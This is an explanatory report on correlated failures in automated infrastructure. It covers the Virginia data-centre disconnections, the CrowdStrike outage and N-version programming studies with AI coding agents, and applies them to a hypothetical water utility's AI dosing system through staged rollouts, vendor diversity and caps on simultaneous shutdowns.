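| Dip | Seconds after the first dip, 2024 | Seconds after the first dip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Under 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 76 | 76 |
| 6 | 82 | 81 |

In 2024, most of the lost load disconnected because of a rule in the data centres' own equipment. The equipment counts voltage dips and, after a certain number, typically three in a minute, switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

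Both the data centre's rule and Dominion's repeated attempts on the power line are reasonable on their own, since three dips in a minute could mean that the grid is about to fail. Together, they caused a fault on one line to lead to the loss of more than a gigawatt of demand.

The 2026 times are compatible with the same rule, since Dominion logged the first loss eight seconds after the third dip. High voltage may have caused the second loss, as PJM says, but that loss came ten seconds after the sixth dip, so some sites may instead have had counters with a higher limit. Dominion's preliminary findings don't identify the settings involved.

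### What had changed by July 2026

NERC's January 2025 review advised grid operators to study how much demand a fault could remove, to consider data centres when setting up automatic reconnection of lines, and to agree with large customers how fast they may return to the grid. The identical timing suggests that Dominion still used the old sequence on this line.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) lists a guideline, an alert about essential actions and the start of work on a binding standard, all in May 2026. Companies had until 3 August, twelve days after the July event, to answer the alert. Dominion Energy's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026), in force from April, included an attachment for large loads. Egan and Choi's *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (2026) reports that by September, Dominion required new kinds of large customer to show that they could stay connected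 through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. Those conditions closely resemble the 2024 event, but many of the data centres running in July evidently either didn't meet the requirement or didn't have to.

No NERC standard was binding on data centres at the time, and PJM's terms of service had no rule about staying connected. The federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write standards only six days earlier. The first batch is due by the end of 2026 and will not cover how long sites must tolerate a disturbance, which NERC expects to address in 2027. PJM sent the regulator a proposal on 16 November. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC also submitted a proposal that month.

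Demand came back faster in 2026, within half an hour instead of hours, but it isn't clear whether the data centres had changed their equipment or just had staff on hand.

### Whether the data centres were at fault

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, disagrees in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, arguing that no single setting was wrong. He says engineers chose cautious limits because losing a rack of servers is expensive and switching to a battery does a data centre no harm. Companies then copied the same designs from one campus to the next, so the campuses disconnected together.

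Both are right about their own side of the meter. Savalia's employer has a stake in the question, but he still wants the industry to give up the counting rule, which supports PJM's case. They disagree mostly about who made the mistake. The settings were reasonable when data centres were too small to affect the grid noticeably, and became harmful as the sites multiplied, though nobody had changed them.

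### When each disconnection causes the next

In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the shared system failed completely. In its final report, published by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, an expert panel identified many interacting causes, including oscillations and poor voltage control. Generators in Spain reduced their output or disconnected, the voltage rose quickly, and more generators disconnected, until the grid collapsed.

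The Spanish sites produced power, whereas the Virginian ones used it, and the panel doesn't blame the generators' protection alone for the blackout. But the blackout shows how much further a cascade can go than the one in Virginia, which stopped after two rounds at most.

### From data centres to automatic AI shutdown

Conventional protection, not an AI, disconnected the Virginia data centres from the grid. Although some of their computers run AI, the event therefore provides no evidence about how often AI fails.

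The lesson still applies to automatic AI shutdown, which can meet the same four conditions, perhaps more easily. One vendor may set the same limits at every site and change them all in one update. Suppose an AI system schedules the charging of 100,000 home batteries that each draw 5 kW, and its fallback is to stop charging. That is safe for any one house, but if a shared alarm triggers it everywhere, 500 MW of demand disappears at once.

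Something similar could happen at Northmere. Suppose four of its works take river water from one long pipeline, and the water moves at 1 metre per second when all four are running. When a works automatically closes its outlet valve, it also shuts its intake, and the water flowing towards it has to stop. The pressure rises by roughly the density of water times the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe times the drop in the water's speed. If all four works stop, the rise is 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1 million pascals, or 10 bar.

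A plant that shuts down adds 2.5 bar to the pressure in the pipe. Two that shut down together add 5 bar, and three add 7.5 bar. If the pipe can take an extra 6 bar, it survives when any two plants shut down together but may burst when three do.

### Tolerating short disturbances

The simplest remedy is to keep each site connected through brief disturbances. A draft rule that PJM (2026) published in September would require a large data centre to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second however far the voltage fell, and longer for shallower dips. All six dips in 2024 were well within that limit. The draft would also ban settings that disconnect a site just because it has counted a certain number of dips. A site whose equipment needs such a setting would have to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. That is just enough to cover both Virginia events, and a seventh dip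 could trigger the counters again.

There is some evidence that adjusting equipment settings helps. In an opinion article, Owens describes a large industrial site in Texas that dropped 400 to 700 MW of demand in eight events up to March 2023. The Texas grid operator reported that the site coped better after engineers changed the settings of its motor drives and controls.

Tolerating disturbances places a burden on the sites. According to Savalia, it lets a disturbance reach further into the building, requires a redesign of some equipment that takes years, and is impossible at some existing sites. PJM's draft gives existing sites until at least November 2027 to comply. The Texas rules, approved in July 2026, exempt the sites most likely to cause the next event, those that were already running or had permission to start by 14 November 2025.

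Northmere could build in tolerance by making the monitor wait for a second bad reading, five minutes after the first. If half of its 44 false alarms a year came from single bad readings, that would remove 22 of them. But chlorine can fall by another 0.1 milligrams per litre during the wait, so the alarm would have to sound at 0.9 instead of 0.8, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

### Spreading the stops out

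Sites can also avoid stopping together by using different limits. Suppose chlorine is falling by 0.02 milligrams per litre every minute at all four works on the pipeline. If they close at 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 instead of all at 0.50, they stop two and a half minutes apart. If each surge dies away within two minutes, the extra pressure in the pipe never exceeds 2.5 bar. However, the works that closes at 0.65 will have more false stops than it would with a limit of 0.50.

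Giving systems different shutdown limits does not keep them from shutting down together when a sudden failure crosses all the limits at once. In 2024 the voltage fell to 40% of normal or lower, so it would have made little difference if some data centres had reacted at 70% and others at 85%.

Delays help against sudden failures too. Each works could wait a random time of up to 20 minutes before closing. With four works, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least three closed within the same two minutes. A fixed order, in which one works closes every five minutes, avoids this, but somebody has to draw it up and keep it current.

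The harm from a delay depends on how much time the process allows. In the earlier example of a wrong coagulant dose, the automatic system had 24 minutes to spare, so the last works could close 15 minutes late without harming anyone. When low chlorine at the outlet triggers the stop, there is no spare time, so the works that wait 5, 10 and 15 minutes would send out 42, 83 and 125 cubic metres of underdosed water, or 250 in all. Data centres have even less time, because their servers can't go without power for minutes.

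### Capping the number of stops

A cap limits how many sites may stop at once, whatever their alarms show. Suppose Northmere's tanks are nearly empty after a hot day, and pipes connect the twelve towns. The twelve works normally deliver 500 cubic metres an hour each, or 6,000 in total. If each can raise its output to 600, ten of them can supply everyone, so Northmere could let the automatic system close at most two outlet valves at once.

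The cap keeps water flowing to every town if the alarms are false, but if the AI is giving all twelve works the wrong coagulant dose, the cap leaves ten of them supplying badly treated water.

The harm depends on which actions the cap covers. If it covers only the valves, the pumps at all twelve works still switch to the fixed ratio after six minutes. Each of the ten open works then sends out the 50 cubic metres it has already dosed badly, 500 in all. If the cap also blocks the switch to the fixed ratio, the ten works send out 6,000 cubic metres of badly dosed water every hour until somebody intervenes. Northmere should cap only the closing of valves, because switching to the fixed ratio doesn't interrupt the supply.

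Even then, the cap tends to block stops when they are most likely to be justified. It first blocks one at the third alarm, which is when Northmere's rule requires the duty engineer to assume a shared cause. By the fourth, a real shared fault is almost certain unless the monitors share an error, in which case the cap prevents a pointless shutdown of the whole company.

A person can sometimes tell the two cases apart in time. The fixed ratio takes over after six minutes, a jar test takes another 20, and the bad water takes 30 to reach the outlet. If tests at two works show that the doses were wrong, the duty engineer has about four minutes to decide whether to lift the cap, which means choosing between badly treated water and pipes without pressure. Head office should decide in advance which is worse for each kind of fault.

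A cap also requires each works to receive a count of how many others have closed, and the data link that carries the count may be down. Northmere could instead choose two works in advance that are always allowed to close. This would not require the link, but the fault may be worst at the other ten.

### Returning in stages

Restarting several sites at once can disturb a shared system as much as shutting them down at once. If all four works on Northmere's pipeline reopened their intakes together, the pressure would swing the other way. NERC's review warns grid operators about the same problem with data centres, although the data centres' return in 2024 caused no significant trouble.

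How fast a site should return depends on how long it has been off the grid. PJM's draft would normally require a data centre to restore at least 90% of its demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Grid operators in Ireland have proposed half a second, according to Owens. A return this fast suits a brief voltage dip, because power stations are still generating enough to meet the missing demand. After several minutes, the grid has adjusted to the lower demand, so a sudden return would disrupt it again. PJM plans to set limits on the speed of return in early 2027.

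Reconnecting sites in stages puts the most risk on those that reconnect last. If 3,800 MW returned in blocks of 500 every five minutes, the last block would spend 35 minutes longer than the first on diesel generators that might fail. At Northmere, the last works to reopen would need the fullest tank.

### Studying the joint effect beforehand

Caps and delays are guesswork unless someone has worked out how many simultaneous shutdowns the shared system can withstand. Owens wants grid operators to identify, for each site and each cluster of sites, the largest demand that could plausibly disappear at once. To do this, the operators would need every data centre's actual protection settings, which owners may not want to share or may not know.

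Savalia reports that planners in Texas who doubt a site's settings are told to assume the worst case, in which the site disconnects from the grid whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and doesn't reconnect during the simulation. This encourages owners to show that their sites do better, because those who can get a more favourable study.

A study also goes out of date, so engineers should repeat it whenever a large site joins or a vendor changes the settings at many sites. The loss in July 2026 was two and a half times that of 2024, so a plan based on the earlier event would have been far too small. Each study should cover more than one kind of disturbance.

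Three valves closing at once could burst Northmere's pipeline. Calculating this takes a few minutes once somebody thinks of it. But the vendor knows which works use the same automatic stop, and the pipeline's engineers know which works share the pipe, so Northmere has to bring them together before either can see the danger.

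## Reducing the links between sites

Northmere has to set up some protections against shared failure before the failure starts. During a flood, a duty engineer can't hold back an update that all twelve works installed last week, train operators on a second AI system, or move the model out of a cloud service that has gone down.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the vendor releases an update to a few sites first and to the rest only if no fault appears. Northmere could run each update at one works for seven days before installing it at the other eleven. If a faulty update has a 20% chance of revealing its fault each day, the chance that the fault goes unnoticed all week is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so Northmere would catch 79% of faulty updates before they reached the other works.

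| Length of trial at one works | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 20% |
| 3 days | 49% |
| 7 days | 79% |
| 14 days | 96% |

If each works had an independent 20% chance of catching the fault each day, a week's trial at three works would have a 99% chance of catching it (1 − 0.8²¹). But if the three monitors share a formula that hides the fault, the extra works add little to the chance of catching it, and three towns receive the bad doses instead of one.

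The trial works should draw from a changeable river, keep a full tank and run a daily jar test. Northmere should also rotate the trial among its works, so that one town doesn't bear the risk of every update and new versions are eventually tested on different water.

The vendor in the tabletop scenario released its update in stages, but on a fixed timetable, so the last eight works were due to receive it at midnight whatever happened at the first four. Each stage should instead wait until a named engineer has reviewed the results of the previous one and agreed to proceed. Because Northmere's AI runs on a shared cloud service, the contract also needs to require the vendor to keep the old and new versions running side by side.

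### Faults that the trial misses

The 79% applies only to faults that can show up at one works in an ordinary week.

| Fault | What happens in the trial week | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A software licence in the update expires on 1 January | Nothing, and then all twelve works lose their AI on the same day | Running a test copy with its clock set forward |
| The new model chooses bad doses for very muddy water | Nothing, because the river stays clear | Replaying saved readings from past floods |
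| The cloud service fails | Nothing, because no update caused the fault | A model that runs at the works |
| The update makes outlet valves close sooner | One works closes early, which the shared pipeline can tolerate | Calculating what happens if they all close |

If a river is very muddy on three random days a year, a week-long trial has a 6% chance of including one. Muddy days tend to cluster, so the real chance is lower. The trial therefore gives the least evidence about how AI handles the crises that Sharma and Pursiainen consider hardest for it. They want operators to limit what AI may do by itself, which helps even when the trial has missed a fault.

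In the earlier list of 20 faults at one works, 5 came from updates, 2 from regional storms and 1 from the cloud service. The other 12 were local. A seven-day trial would cut the update faults from 5 to about 1, so shared faults would fall from 8 to about 4. Northmere would then have a fault at all twelve works about every 14 years instead of every 7.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the US cyber-security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

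The software, called Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version released in February, which introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields. The code that fed the rule supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read a value there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

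Several checks missed the mistake. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st field, and the program that validated new rules assumed that 21 values would arrive. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March, but with a test rule that didn't expose the mismatch. Four rules released that spring worked, and CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists those successes among the company's reasons for releasing the July rules.

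A trial of the July file would almost certainly have caught the fault, because computers crashed soon after they received it, though testing the February version would probably have missed it, since no rule yet used the 21st field. CrowdStrike sent such files quickly so that customers could detect new kinds of attack, and it regarded them as configuration data, separate from code. Northmere could make the same mistake by treating a new alarm limit or an edited dose table as data that needs no trial. Either can stop a works, just as a new model can, so both should go through the trial.

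CrowdStrike then changed Falcon to check how many values it has before it reads one, and added automated tests that try a specific value in every field. A new rule now has to pass a small trial, known as canary testing, before it goes to successively larger groups of computers. CrowdStrike waits between groups to collect data on the rule's effects and can withdraw the rule if a problem appears. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules.

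CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new test procedures and release stages as complete on 6 August, 18 days after the crash. If the company could add them that quickly, it could probably have added them before the crash.

The failure didn't involve AI, since CrowdStrike's detection rules are separate from the AI models in Falcon. But it shows how one link between computers can make them fail together, however different their owners are. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so a company with a mix of systems lost only some of its computers.

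### N-version programming

Engineers have long tried to build in differences of this kind. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about one input in 330,000.

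Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities, without communicating with each other, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs ran on a million random inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson later found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused the majority of the joint failures.

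Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused critics of misdescribing their work and noted that they had examined only whether the programs' failures are independent. Using several programs can still be safer than using one, even if they share some faults.

It may be impossible to establish by testing whether programs that almost never fail do so independently of each other. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify taking it for granted.

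### Why separate work produces the same faults

A small example shows how much more often unrelated systems fail together when they face the same difficult cases. Suppose a river is easy to treat on 90% of days and hard on 10%. Two AI systems from unrelated vendors never fail on easy days, and each fails on one hard day in ten, so each fails on 1% of all days. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one day in 10,000 (1% × 1%). Because they face the same hard days, they fail together on one day in 1,000 (10% × 10% × 10%).

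The statisticians' term for the difference is covariance:

chance that both fail = (failure rate of the first × failure rate of the second) + covariance

In this example, 0.001 = 0.0001 + 0.0009. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. The covariance is positive when the same conditions are hard for both. It can also be negative. If one dosing system failed only in floods and the other only in hard frosts, they would never fail on the same day, which is better than if their failures were independent.

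Buying from a second vendor solves only part of the problem. Ghanem points out that two companies can have separate staff, management and finances and still license the same model, or train their own models on the same public data. Two dosing vendors, for example, might both have trained their models on the same river records.

Ghanem expects a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule or a mathematical proof, to be independent of an AI's errors for the faults it covers. Northmere already has two such rules: the formula in its monitor and the fixed ratio. They are cruder than a second AI but less likely to make the first AI's mistakes.

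Northmere could test this with a ratio that Ghanem proposes. Engineers divide the rate at which a checker misses the AI's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors that someone else planted. Northmere's monitor misses 5% of faults in general. If it missed 15% of the AI's own faults, the ratio would be 3, and the monitor would be much less independent than it looked.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with AI

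Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the same kind of entry test as in 1986, which required completing 200 cases without an error. These 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

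More than half of the programs, 27, made no errors. But two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when agents from different companies had written them or when one was in Pascal and the other in Rust.

One mistake in geometry explains most of this. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Another group of errors came from an ambiguity in the specification, which adding more programmers would not remove.

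Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look better than it was for a typical program. One bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but a longer entry test could also have removed it.

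Voting can't fix a mistake that most of the programs share. The groups that did fail failed on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 419. If two of the three programs made the geometry mistake, they outvoted the third, and the group gave nearly as many wrong answers as one of the faulty programs alone.

The experiment used one specification and one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language, so other tasks could give different results. Newer models have also replaced many of those it tested.

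### Voting among five programs

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more varied tasks. Twelve language models, several of them old or small, wrote programs for 224 contest-style programming problems. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and let the rest vote in groups.

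| | Completely correct | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 88% | |
| Three programs | 90% | 43% |
| Five programs | 91% | 44% |

The last column shows the improvement as a share of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The share was less than half for five programs, and adding the fourth and fifth hardly changed it. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%.

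Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. An engineer would most want a second opinion on these inputs. Telling a model to think step by step, or to find an unusual solution, made almost no difference to the overlap. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the model made the largest.

Groups from a single model nevertheless gave completely correct answers more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%). Stronger models had more programs that passed the basic tests, so they probably formed more of the single-model groups. A company that adds a weaker system for variety can have more failures overall.

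Some pairs of models overlapped much less than others, so Northmere should compare candidates on the same saved readings before choosing a second vendor. The earlier finding that language models from different companies often pick the same wrong answer is another reason to measure the overlap.

N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). AI has made extra versions much cheaper to write, but somebody still has to test each one and keep it up to date.

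### Running the model at the works

Northmere could also put a copy of the model on a computer at each works. The vendor would still train the model centrally, but each works could calculate doses without the cloud.

| | One model in the cloud | A copy at each works |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or internet failure | Can stop new set points at all twelve works | Dosing continues |
| Broken computer | The vendor can usually switch to another | That works uses the fixed ratio until somebody replaces it |
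| Updates | Can reach all twelve at once | Staff can install them one works at a time, but may leave some works on old versions |
| Intruder | One break-in at the vendor may affect every works | Has to enter each works, unless they share passwords or an infected update |
| Comparing works | The vendor can see all the measurements | Each works has to send its measurements to head office |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a workshop report on AI in infrastructure that earlier remote connections also gave attackers new ways in. With a local model, Northmere could adopt the one-way data flow that the nine agencies prefer and still send measurements out for comparison.

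Dosing models can be small enough to run on an ordinary industrial computer. If a plant depends on a large language model, the equipment to run it might be too expensive to buy for every site.

Local copies of the model remove only faults in the connection and the cloud service. All twelve copies would still make the same mistake in a flood. Running the model locally removes just one of the 20 listed faults.

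### Separate groups

Northmere could divide its works into two groups of six, each with its own vendor, servers, passwords and update schedule, to stop a fault in the model itself from reaching every works. An AI agent with a login for one group would have no access to the other.

With separate groups, each works runs only one AI system, so a fault is as harmful as before at the works it reaches, but it reaches fewer of them. Voting would instead have every works run several systems and use, for example, the middle of three doses, so that a single absurd value had no effect.

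Groups of six works would suit Northmere, because its three repair teams can just about restore six before the tanks run out, if nothing delays them. The company should also split up the four works on its shared pipeline, with two in each group. If one group then shuts down, the extra pressure is 5 bar, and the pipe can take 6. Neighbouring towns should also be in different groups, so that one can supply the other.

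Groups can have hidden connections. The two vendors might rent computers from the same cloud company, or the same technician might set up both systems. Northmere can find some of these links by disconnecting one group completely and checking whether the other still runs, and others by asking the vendors what they buy and from whom.

The table shows the effect of adding each measure in turn. It uses the invented list of 20 faults and assumes that half of the storms that make one vendor's AI fail also make the other's fail.

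| Arrangement | Fault at all twelve works | Fault at one group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | Every 7 years | |
| Seven-day trial of updates | Every 14 years | |
| Trial and local models | Every 18 years | |
| Trial, local models and two vendors | Every 55 years | Every 13 years |

With two vendors, Northmere has shared faults more often, because either vendor can cause one. But most affect six works, and the company has enough staff to handle that many.

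### What separation costs

A second vendor doubles the number of models to test. If each vendor releases an update every month, Northmere would need 24 trial weeks a year instead of 12. Its engineers would also learn about each system more slowly, because the company has about 4.4 AI faults a year and only about two would involve each vendor's system. Each vendor would also see half as many floods.

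The quality of the second vendor's AI matters more than any of this. If it had faults three times as often as the first vendor's, the total would double from 4.4 a year to 8.8.

Staged rollout has a different drawback, because it delays security fixes at eleven works. Assume that one update in 50 is faulty, and that a faulty update and an attack would do equal damage at each works. The trial then prevents damage from a faulty update in 2% × 79% = 1.6% of updates. Waiting a week is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through the unrepaired weakness during that week is below 1.6%. That will be true of most fixes, but probably not of fixes for weaknesses that criminals are already using.

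Northmere needs a faster route for those, but that route should shorten the trial instead of skipping it. CrowdStrike's July file went out by a fast route, and an hour's trial on a few computers would have revealed the fault.

We can also measure the benefits in money. In the earlier storm example, six works ran dry at a cost of 6 million, and the fallback failed in one in ten shared faults. A fault shared by all twelve works therefore costs 600,000 on average in lost supply.

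| Measure | Saving in lost supply per year |
|---|---|
| Seven-day trial of updates | 43,000 |
| Local models | 11,000 |
| Second vendor | 22,000 |

The trial is the obvious first step because it saves the most and needs no new equipment. A second vendor would almost certainly cost Northmere more than 22,000 a year, although a company with hundreds of sites might reach a different conclusion.

These savings do not include harm to health, and they make no distinction between kinds of shared fault. The fixed ratio would handle most bad updates, so the trial's real saving in lost supply is smaller than the figure in the table. The fixed ratio is most likely to fail in a storm, when a second vendor might help. But Northmere should first extend the dose table to cover worse floods, because that takes a few weeks of an engineer's time and helps whichever AI is running.

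### Acting while change is still cheap

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that infrastructure companies and governments make AI more resilient now, before it is so deeply built in that changing course becomes impractical or too expensive. They are particularly concerned that AI investment is concentrated in a handful of companies. A Carnegie paper of January 2024 gave a similar warning about cloud providers, and they write that several large outages have since shown the danger. They also think people are now enthusiastic enough about AI to accept the cost of making it more resilient.

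Their argument about timing applies to Northmere. Before it signs a contract, the company can ask for control over update dates, a copy of its own data and a standard connection that another vendor's AI could use. Once all twelve works depend on the vendor and the engineers who remember the old dosing methods have retired, these terms will be harder to get and less useful.

AI is changing so fast that a second system bought this year could soon be obsolete. That is a good reason to put off buying one, but not to put off the contract terms, which make it cheaper to switch later.
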